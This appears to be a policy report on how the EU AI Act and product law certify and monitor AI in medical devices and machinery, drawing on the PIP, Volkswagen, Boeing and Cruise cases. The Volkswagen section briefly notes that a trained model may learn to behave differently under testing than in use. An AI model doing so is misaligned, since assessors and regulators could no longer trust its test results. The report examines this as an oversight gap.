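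For the AI requirements, parts of Annex VII to the AI Act give the body further powers. Where relevant, the company must give it full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary through a remote connection. The body can ask for more evidence or tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out suitable tests itself. It can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have failed. If the body refuses an application because of the training data, the company must retrain the model before applying again.

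The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendment would have removed the references to these powers from Article 43(3), which covers AI in products. BSI, a British certification group with a notified body in the Netherlands, warned that notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test the datasets, so bias or gaps in the data might go undetected (BSI, 2026). The final law restored every reference that BSI had asked for.

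Medical devices therefore keep this protection as long as they stay in Section A, but machinery loses it. A notified body assessing a robot arm's person detector works under machinery law, which gives it no matching right to test the training images, and the Commission does not have to add one.

A right to see test data is also useful only if the body has something to compare them with. To check the retinal software independently, a body would need photographs the company has never seen, with specialists' diagnoses. Collecting a few thousand of these for one application would be expensive, so bodies will probably rely mostly on the maker's tests and look for flaws in how it ran them.

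### Who pays the notified body, and who supervises it?

The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a body that gains a reputation for strictness risks losing customers. EU product laws contain safeguards against the resulting pressure to be lenient. Assessors' pay must not depend on the results of their assessments. A device maker may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse a certificate.

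These rules prevent the crudest forms of shopping around, but a maker can still ask other companies which body raises the fewest questions before it applies. The government could remove the financial link between makers and assessors by paying the assessors from a fund and assigning them to makers, though taxpayers or an industry levy would have to cover the cost.

A national authority designates each notified body, monitors it and can withdraw its designation. The Commission can investigate if it doubts a body's competence. Standards of supervision vary, however. Team NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in its October 2025 *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* that national authorities may interpret the requirements differently, and asked for uniform assessments of notified bodies.

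Team NB also complains that qualified specialists are expensive and that many makers send incomplete files, which then need several rounds of review. It wants clear rules for billing makers for this extra work. Such charges would encourage makers to send better files, but a body could also earn more by asking for another round.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

According to the most quoted figure on capacity, only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices intend to seek designation under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE attributes this figure to Team NB, but its source is a Politico article. In its own submission, Team NB warns of shortages without giving a count. No newer count appears to have been published by early December 2026.

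The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes intentions before the July amendment and counts organisations instead of assessors. The 20 might already handle most AI devices if they include the largest bodies, but if they are mainly small ones, the shortage could be much worse than the figure suggests. Both sides in the dispute over where AI duties belong cite the shortage, and the certifiers have a commercial interest in how the EU solves it.

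The law lets existing Section A bodies assess AI before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that the authorities have already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and competence. But BSI points out that the authorities checked the competence of medical device bodies before the AI Act existed, so they checked whether staff could assess medical devices, not AI.

It is unclear when this power ends. Recital 18 of the European Union's amending law describes a power that lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, to late January 2028. On that reading, the power would lapse about six months before the AI duties for products start. The operative text, however, gives no end date and requires only that the body *apply* for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

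The operative text should prevail over the recital. A body that applies in time could then argue that it may keep assessing AI while the authority considers its application. But the article does not expressly allow this or specify what happens to unfinished assessments if the authority refuses. BSI had asked legislators to clarify what bodies could do during the 18 months, but the final text leaves much of this open. A cautious maker would choose a body that expects to have its full designation before August 2028.

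BSI wants authorities to treat the new designation as an extension of the old one, so that they examine only a body's AI skills. The amendment allows a single application under both laws only where the sectoral law provides for one, and BSI says the Medical Device Regulation does not.

Bodies will be designated for specific products and kinds of AI, using codes in a new Annex XIV. To assess the retinal software, a body would need the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images. Systems that learn from their environment and generative systems each have their own code, while agentic AI comes under a code for emerging technologies. These codes should stop a body that knows only locked image models from certifying an adaptive system, but they could also leave makers of adaptive systems with very few bodies to choose from.

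Machinery has no code because it moved to Section B. The authorities will use the Machinery Regulation's own competence rules to judge whether a body that assesses machinery understands AI.

### PIP: the product was not the one in the file

Outside assessors have missed serious faults in products that contained no AI. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) and examined its design file, which specified medical-grade silicone. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, and a British review later found the implants roughly twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

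TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or order tests of the implants. The purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors discovered the fraud at the factory in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures.

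A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that device law at the time placed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test products or read business records. But a body with evidence of a possible breach had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court left liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

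The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to carry out an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test a sample of the products or of the production process during the audit. Authorities from other countries and the Commission also help assess these bodies.

A software company could commit the same fraud by having one model assessed and selling another. For a locked model, this is easier to detect than the wrong silicone. An assessor can compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the model's file changes, and compare it with the hash of the copy in a hospital. This does not work for an adaptive system, whose parameters are supposed to change, and it may not be possible for a model on a supplier's server. In that case, the older method of checking the maker's invoices might help, because they could show that it had switched to a cheaper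 language model.

### Volkswagen: the product recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed official emissions tests in Europe and the United States. American carmakers certify safety themselves, but they need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before sale. In both places, the certificate correctly recorded that a car had met the emissions limits in a laboratory.

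The engine software detected the emissions test from signs such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, then switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The authorities missed it because they relied on a fixed, published test and did not routinely examine the engine's code. EU law had banned such devices since 2007, but the ban alone did not provide a way to find them.

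Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by driving with measuring equipment in the car. Their results, published in 2014, showed one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the limit. California officials and the EPA investigated, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

Since 2017, the EU's approval rules have included emissions tests on real roads. Carmakers must now disclose software strategies that alter emission controls. The 2018 vehicle approval regulation requires countries to test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations a year. It also lets the Commission test cars itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

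Assessors of AI can copy the varied and unpredictable tests, but they cannot expect to find the same kind of evidence. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-recognition code on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had ordered it. A trained model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code will show this. Independent measurement is also harder, because a clinic may not learn for months that its software missed a tumour, whereas a meter in a car's boot gives a reading within seconds.

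### Boeing 737 MAX: the system changed and the analysis did not

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which affected how it handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died.

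The FAA had allowed Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, a common arrangement in aviation. An early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds, even though it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

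Airlines could not fly the MAX again until Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time it was triggered. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires makers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems to the FAA. The law also gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and requires closer review of assumptions about pilots.

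Two of these mistakes could easily happen with AI. A maker could retrain a model late in development and leave the old test results in the technical file. An assessor should therefore check that every important test used the version the company intends to sell. A maker could also count on a doctor or driver to catch the system's errors without measuring how often they do. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight, but an assessor who only reads the instructions for use will not find out whether that oversight works.

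Boeing's technical remedy carries over less well to AI. MCAS was a conventional program that did what its engineers had specified, and investigators could trace its commands to a false sensor reading. Adding a second sensor helps because two sensors seldom fail in the same way at once, whereas two AI models trained on similar scans may well miss the same tumour.

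## What finds failures that appear after certification?

Surgeons noticed that PIP's breast implants were rupturing, university researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust on the road, and two crashes exposed the fault in the 737 MAX. Product law imposes two duties meant to collect this kind of evidence deliberately. *Post-market monitoring* requires a maker to gather and act on data about a product in use. *Incident reporting* requires the maker to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong.

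### What must companies watch and report?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*. The provider therefore can't just wait for complaints. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would help in CERRE's example of a hospital where an update to one model disrupts two others. Hospitals must follow the system's instructions for monitoring it and pass on relevant information, so the quality of the data depends partly on what the provider asks for.

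The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which a notified body can read before sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, 11 months before the duties for products start, to publish guidance with a template.

Article 73 of the Act covers *serious incidents*, which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban on sale, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission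 Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law. If retinal software misses a patient's disease and the patient loses their sight, the maker reports this under device law. If the software regularly misses disease in one ethnic group, the maker may have to report that under the AI Act too, possibly to a different authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit such reports to large-scale infringements. The Act required the guidance by August 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

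EU device law limits this exception's effect on patients because it covers more incidents than the AI Act. A device maker must also report an incident that *might* have led to death or serious harm. If tumour-marking software misses a tumour and a radiologist happens to spot it the next day, device law may require a report. The AI Act's definition covers only incidents that lead to harm, so makers of lifts or toys with high-risk AI need not report such near misses under Article 73.

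The table compares the main reporting duties. The American crash rules are those that took effect in June 2025.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities and the Commission |
| EU device law | Actual or possible death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a serious public health threat | National authorities; the public sees safety notices sent to users |
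| US device law | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | The FDA, with an edited version in a public database |
| US crash reporting | A crash with the automated system on at some point in the 30 seconds before it | 5 days if severe; monthly for less serious crashes of automated driving systems | NHTSA, with an edited version online |

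US hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries connected with devices, whereas EU device law only requires countries to encourage hospitals to report. Under the AI Act, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

The table simplifies the dates for the AI Act's duties. The European Union's 2026 amendment postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems, but not Articles 72 and 73, which formally began to apply in August 2026. These articles have no practical effect yet, because no system counts as high-risk until that chapter applies. The exemption for older designs covers the monitoring duty as well as the design requirements. Models that stay unchanged for years are especially exposed to drift, but any duty to look for it in exempt products has to come from sectoral law.

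### What do reports about AI devices contain?

The longest record of failures in AI products comes from US medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 devices and the 943 adverse event reports they could link to them from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may simply have reported more diligently than others.

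Most of the reports would not help anyone investigate a model. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. An investigator needs to know where and when an AI system failed because its accuracy can depend on the hospital and its patients. In 73% of the reports, nobody had recorded whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

The categories were also unreliable. Makers had classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, but some were user errors, such as a glucose test with an expired strip. Two reports concerned deaths, but the evidence didn't point to the device in either case. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. This was reported as an injury, although the maker traced the error to one of its human analysts.

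The number of reports is a poor guide to danger. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, both for failing to send an emergency alert to the right people. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Babic and colleagues can therefore show only that the database is a weak tool for judging whether AI devices are more or less safe than other devices.

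Recalls are another source of evidence, because they show when a company or regulator judged a problem serious enough to act on. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to US recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events.

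About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that take the 510(k) route. Many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, but the pattern remains when the researchers allow for this. They estimate that 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year, and only another 3.1% over the next two years. This looks more like faults present from the start than slow drift, though drift may also be less likely to lead to a recall because nobody notices it.

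Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). That supports asking for better tests before sale but does not prove that testing would have prevented the recalls. Listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with other companies. They sold about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, perhaps because they rush products to market or because more people use their products and find the faults. The study left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it would miss cases where a maker quietly fixed a model whose performance was declining.

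*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found weaker evidence for the link between validation and recalls. Of the 903 devices studied, 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but after adjusting for other factors, the study could not rule out that clinical evidence made no difference. Products that combined software with hardware had over four times the recall hazard of software alone, perhaps partly because a broken component is easier to spot than a bad prediction.

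Ren and colleagues also added safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 77 devices in either the American reports or the European notices, only 16 were in both. The two sources record different things, so some mismatch is normal, but an authority that checks only its own records could miss a warning from abroad. The most common problems among the recalled devices concerned how people used the product, and a test of the model alone would not find those problems.

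AI medical devices seem to have fewer reported problems than other devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than the rates for other devices on the 510(k) route. They may be safer, since many only help a doctor to read an image. But some of their failures may also go unreported because they are harder to notice. A ruptured implant causes pain that brings the patient back to the surgeon, whereas a scan with a missed tumour looks like a healthy one until the patient falls ill.

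### Can a form for broken devices record a loss of accuracy?

Incident forms record what happened to one patient on one day, but a gradual loss of accuracy is a change in a rate. Suppose tumour-marking software used to find 90% of tumours and now finds 85%. Of every 100 patients with a tumour, it misses 15 instead of 10. A doctor who learns of one missed tumour cannot tell whether it is one of the 10 the maker expected or one of the 5 extra, and it is more likely to be one of the 10.

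Babic and colleagues likewise note that individual reports can miss faulty predictions. If software gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. The error becomes clear only across many patients, for example if the software gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease.

European law comes closer to covering the problem. Device law counts a deterioration in performance as an incident, and the European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example of an incident or malfunction. But the AI Act requires a report only if the drop causes one of the serious harms it lists, and somebody still has to trace the harm back to the drop.

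The most promising tool is *trend reporting* under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. A maker must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The maker specifies in advance how it will identify such a rise. Because trend reporting tracks rates, it could reveal drift, but only if the maker counts the errors. A maker that relies on complaints will count very few of them.

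Babic and colleagues propose that US makers report every three months on known changes in training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients still get similar results. This would warn the FDA earlier that a model was being used in a different kind of hospital, but it would not by itself show how many tumours the model was missing there.

### How many patients does it take to notice?

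A maker that wants to measure the loss directly has to look at patients who really have the disease. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it has happened. The number of confirmed cases it needs is about

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

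The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots describe how much results vary by chance at each level of sensitivity, and 0.05 is the fall in sensitivity.

If 1% of the people scanned have a tumour, the maker needs verified outcomes for about 25,000 patients to get about 250 tumour cases. A hospital that scans 5,000 people a year would take five years to supply that many outcomes.

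The maker can't avoid this by checking only the patients whose scans the software marked. The missed tumours are all among the other patients, and if nobody follows them up, the software will appear to find every tumour. Checking a random sample of those patients is also slow. If the software finds 90% of tumours and wrongly marks 10% of healthy scans, only about one in 890 of the scans it clears contains a tumour. Doctors will find some of these tumours only when the patient returns with symptoms a year or more later.

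Combining data from several hospitals gathers cases faster but can hide a local problem. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size pool their results, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% at one of them because of a new scanner. Combined sensitivity drops only to 89.5%. Detecting that change would take about 22,600 confirmed cases, or more than two million patients.

A large fall in sensitivity is much easier to detect. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, about 20 confirmed cases would usually be enough, or some 2,000 patients. So monitoring can take only months to catch a model that has stopped working at a hospital, while a loss of five percentage points may go undetected for years. A maker that repeats the test every month also needs a stricter limit on false alarms, which further raises the number of cases and patients required.

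There are cheaper ways to look for particular causes. When a hospital buys a scanner, the software maker could run the software on images of known tumours from the same scanner model at other sites. National cancer registries could supply later diagnoses without a separate follow-up of each patient, if privacy law and the hospitals' record systems allow it. The first method would not detect a change in the patients, and the second would still give results only after the diagnoses are made.

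### Why can't an alarm on the inputs settle it?

Because outcomes arrive late, companies often monitor the data that go into a model. A program can compare this month's scans with those in the original tests and raise an alarm if the image contrast, the patients' ages or some other feature has shifted. This doesn't require diagnoses and can detect a shift within days.

Such an alarm detects *covariate shift*, a change in the mix of inputs that may not affect accuracy. For example, if a hospital starts scanning more young adults, the software may read their scans just as well. If the alarm sounds often without any loss of accuracy, staff will learn to ignore it.

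A missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. An alarm that monitors the software's inputs can miss *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answer. Suppose a new infection makes patients deteriorate quickly although their temperature and pulse look normal at first. The software that sorts emergency patients receives the same range of values as before, so the alarm does not go off while the software puts very sick people at the back of the queue.

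Monitoring the outputs would not reliably reveal a fall in sensitivity either. In the group of 25,000 patients, the tumour-marking software would normally mark about 2,700 scans, most of them false alarms. If its sensitivity fell to 85%, it would mark about 12 fewer, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 50.

Alarms of both kinds are still useful, because a sudden change in images after a scanner upgrade is a good reason to check accuracy straight away. A maker can use them to decide where to look first, but it needs confirmed diagnoses to know whether patients are at risk.

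### What happened when a regulator relied on Cruise's account?

Car crashes are much easier to notice than missed tumours. In the United States, companies have had to report crashes involving automated systems to NHTSA since 2021, but they can ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential, including the software version and the description of the crash. This makes it hard for outsiders to link a series of crashes to a particular update.

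The system depends heavily on honest reports, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A Cruise robotaxi hit a woman, then dragged her along the road as it pulled over instead of staying where it was, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

Cruise employees met officials from NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it, and planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it. A poor internet connection interfered with the video, according to a later review by a law firm Cruise had hired. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, while Cruise insisted it had shown the whole recording at the first meeting.

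Access to the recording made it possible to correct the official account, because anyone who watched to the end could see what the car had done. But the correction took 11 days, while other Cruise cars kept driving with the same fault. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, and two days later the company stopped driverless trips nationwide. No other measure removed the danger as quickly. California could suspend the permits because Cruise needed them to operate in the state, whereas NHTSA has no permit to withdraw.

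In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. The recall dealt with the technical fault but not with the false reporting, which regulators and prosecutors penalized later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. It also paid $112,500 to another California regulator and a criminal fine of $500,000, and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company, so the fines alone were unlikely to deter Cruise, and losing its permits cost it far more.

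European authorities would have similar powers over high-risk AI in Section A products. They can demand the logs under a provider's control and restrict or withdraw a product, and the European Commission's text of Article 73 forbids changes that could spoil the evidence. They could also often get evidence from someone other than the maker. Cruise both built and operated its robotaxis, but a clinic that buys retinal software is independent of the maker and must report serious incidents itself. The clinic's logs would be less conclusive than Cruise's video, because they might contain thousands of photographs and the software's answers, and an inspector would still need specialists to establish which answers were wrong.

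## Should AI duties for products sit in the AI Act or in product law?

A company that makes retinal software must follow both device law and the AI Act because medical devices are in Section A of the Act's Annex I. If legislators moved devices to Section B, as they did with machinery, the Act's duties would apply to the company only through device law. Manufacturers, doctors, consumer groups, unions and certifiers have argued about this choice since late 2025.

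### How machinery moved and devices stayed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties for products but still apply them directly, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement by MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers. On 16 December 2025, the Commission published a separate proposal to reform device law, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would move medical devices, including laboratory tests, to Section B.

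So the Commission had made two conflicting proposals on this point within a month. The AI clause is a small part of the device reform, which is mainly about cost and delay. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the current rules.

Parliament went further than either proposal. On 26 March 2026, it voted by a large majority to abolish Section A and move all of Section A's laws to Section B, including those on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. Industry had campaigned for this, and 48 trade associations signed a joint letter that month. According to DIGITALEUROPE, which supported the move, 32 organisations signed a letter against it on 7 April.

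The Council of member states wanted to keep applying both laws, and it got its way for most products. On 7 May, negotiators reached a deal that moved only machinery out of Section A, after sustained pressure from Germany, according to MedTech Europe. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission gained the power to limit AI Act duties that device law already covers. MedTech Europe announced the same day that it would seek to move medical devices through the device reform.

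The consumer organisation BEUC and its allies object to reopening the question so soon. Their joint letter of 15 July, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), notes that a draft opinion in Parliament's internal market committee rejected the move. That committee helped prepare Parliament's March position.

Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. This suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. It is unclear whether the committee strengthened the AI duties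 that the Commission would have to carry over into device law, which may matter more than the move itself. Devices remain in Section A until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

### Why manufacturers prefer product law

Medical device law already requires a maker to manage risks, run a quality system, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor its product after sale. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, written for MedTech Europe, Olbrechts (2026) argues that for software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples, a separate procedure for the AI part would repeat this work without adding any useful safety check.

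Olbrechts's other example, a glucose monitor, shows why manufacturers want specialists in the product to judge its AI. If the monitor wrongly shows high blood sugar, a patient may inject insulin they don't need. An assessor can't judge how dangerous that error is without knowing how patients use the reading. Olbrechts concludes that the risk from the model can't be separated from the risk from the device.

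DIGITALEUROPE adds that the two laws use conflicting concepts. Medical device law requires action after a "significant change" and the AI Act after a "substantial modification", so a manufacturer has to assess the same update under both tests and may get different results. The association also contrasts the Act's duty to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" with device law, which allows a risk if the medical benefit justifies it.

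The two laws do conflict over changes, but they conflict less over risk than DIGITALEUROPE suggests. Both tell makers to reduce risk as far as possible, and the AI Act, like device law, lets them accept the risk that remains after reasonable measures. Suppose a maker could make tumour-marking software more sensitive, but this would cause more false alarms. Device law expressly lets the maker weigh the extra tumours found against the unnecessary biopsies. The AI Act has no equivalent wording, so the maker would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Guidance could probably resolve that difference without moving the AI duties into product law.

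DIGITALEUROPE's practical arguments concern the shortage of assessors and the delay in AI standards. It expects that under Section B, each sector's technical committees would adapt the general standards to their own products. Manufacturers could then keep assessing their own products in sectors that allow it.

### Why doctors, unions and consumer groups prefer the AI Act

TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of TÜV companies, produced the most quoted evidence against the transfer. It found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The exception is presumably the Machinery Regulation, which has rules on self-evolving behaviour. TÜV AI.Lab concluded that moving these products to Section B would in effect exempt them.

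DIGITALEUROPE fairly replies that the count describes the laws before anyone has added AI requirements to them. The count also doesn't show that the 11 laws leave AI unregulated. Device law requires makers to validate their software, and notified bodies have certified products with AI under it for years. But the count does weaken the complaint about duplication, because the AI Act's rules on training data can hardly duplicate a sectoral law that has none.

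BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sent two days before the May deal, takes this argument too far when it claims that there is "no duplication to streamline because there is no equivalence". The legislators accepted that duties on risk and quality management can overlap. The letter is more convincing on toys. The EU's new toy safety law relies on the AI Act as its main tool for AI risks, so moving toys to Section B would have removed that tool before anyone had written a replacement.

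Doctors are mainly concerned about how AI is used inside the hospital. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a hospital to assign people to oversee a high-risk system, check the data the hospital controls and report problems. The German Medical Association (2026) points out that device law has no concept of a "deployer", so it has no one to assign these duties to. The association supports the device reform in general but argues that human oversight is too important to leave to delegated acts.

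The German Medical Association also objects to the Commission's plan to delete the rule that makers must have enough financial cover for liability claims and the rule that makes a foreign maker's EU representative jointly liable. After the PIP scandal, insurance required by French law compensated women in France but did not cover women elsewhere. The association argues that injured patients need stronger rights if the EU relaxes checks before sale, and that the reform would weaken both the checks and patients' rights.

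Device law already treats deteriorating performance as an incident and requires makers to monitor their products, though it often fails to catch a slow decline. Some critics therefore overstate what patients would lose. The European Medical Students' Association (EMSA), for example, warns that the rules would no longer cover model drift.

The German trade union confederation DGB warned the country's labour minister in a letter on 23 March that the transfer would remove protections from people who work alongside machines. The deal reached six weeks later included the transfer of machinery.

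### Who would profit?

DIGITALEUROPE and MedTech Europe represent companies that would have to pay for compliance, while their opponents in the certification industry sell the assessments. DIGITALEUROPE accuses the certifiers of defending "a stream of mandatory third-party assessments". TÜV-Verband's *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, does list the system of independent testing among its aims for medical device law. TÜV-Verband also opposes abolishing recertification.

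The accusation is more plausible for toys than for medical devices. Most diagnostic software needs assessment by a notified body under device law, whichever section it is in, so TÜV companies would keep much of that work after a transfer. They would lose more in sectors where manufacturers could go back to assessing their own products.

BEUC and the doctors' organisations do not sell assessments. The hospital federation HOPE, which signed the April letter, arguably has an interest in opposing the AI Act, since the Act places duties on its members as deployers. Hospitals would also benefit from better information from makers, but HOPE's defence of the Act is hard to dismiss as a campaign for less work.

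### Is there really a second assessment?

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the maker of a device or robot goes through a single procedure, the sectoral one. DIGITALEUROPE writes that the maker must go through two procedures that "cannot be merged into one", but later in the same document it describes the rule correctly and makes the narrower complaint that a single procedure can still contain duplicated requirements.

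DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that the Act had no mechanism for removing overlaps was stronger in April than it is now, because the July amendment created one through delegated acts due by August 2027. Nobody can tell yet how much work these acts will save, and a cautious Commission might remove very few overlaps.

BEUC goes too far in the other direction in describing the problem as already solved. It is right that makers can prepare one technical file and one declaration of conformity, and that the same authorities supervise the product. But it also says the Digital Omnibus lets notified bodies apply only once, and according to the certifier BSI, device law does not provide for that option.

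Moving devices to Section B would remove the need for a separate designation under the AI Act, but it would not fix the shortage of expertise. Olbrechts accepts that not all notified bodies have the skills to assess AI and calls for investment in them. A body that lacks the expertise to judge the training data for retinal software would still lack it under device law.

Device specialists assess the product in both arrangements, so the argument about specialist knowledge is also weaker than manufacturers suggest. The choice of section mainly affects who writes the detailed AI requirements and how much freedom they have.

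### Would a transfer keep every duty?

DIGITALEUROPE maintains that all the high-risk obligations would remain and only the procedure would change. Whether that is true depends on how legislators instruct the Commission, and their instructions differ a great deal. The table compares the instructions in the machinery law, the Commission's original proposal for devices, and the existing rules for vehicles.

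| | Machinery | Medical devices (proposal) | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 8 to 15 on the AI system | The Commission must reflect them | The Commission takes them into account | The Commission takes them into account |
| Quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports | The Commission must reflect them | Not in the instruction, though device law has rules on most of them | Not in the instruction |
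| Duties of hospitals, employers and other deployers | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Level of protection | Consistent with the AI Act | Not specified | Not specified |
| Deadline | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | None | None |

The proposal for devices is much weaker than the law on machinery. It would empower the Commission to add requirements for new technologies to device law, but would not oblige it to. The Commission would have to "take into account" Articles 8 to 15 only if it chose to adopt such rules for high-risk AI. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that under Section B the high-risk requirements would not apply to a device unless a Commission act expressly applied them.

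Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned before the March vote that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful high-risk obligations. This fairly describes the AI Act's role on the first day after a transfer, but the maker would still have to satisfy device law and its notified body.

The German Medical Association wants devices to stay in Section A. As a fallback, it proposes requiring the Commission to "include" the AI Act's requirements, particularly on human oversight, along with the duties of deployers, so that patients get the same protection. If the Commission only had to take the requirements into account, it could consider the rules on training data and still decide against them.

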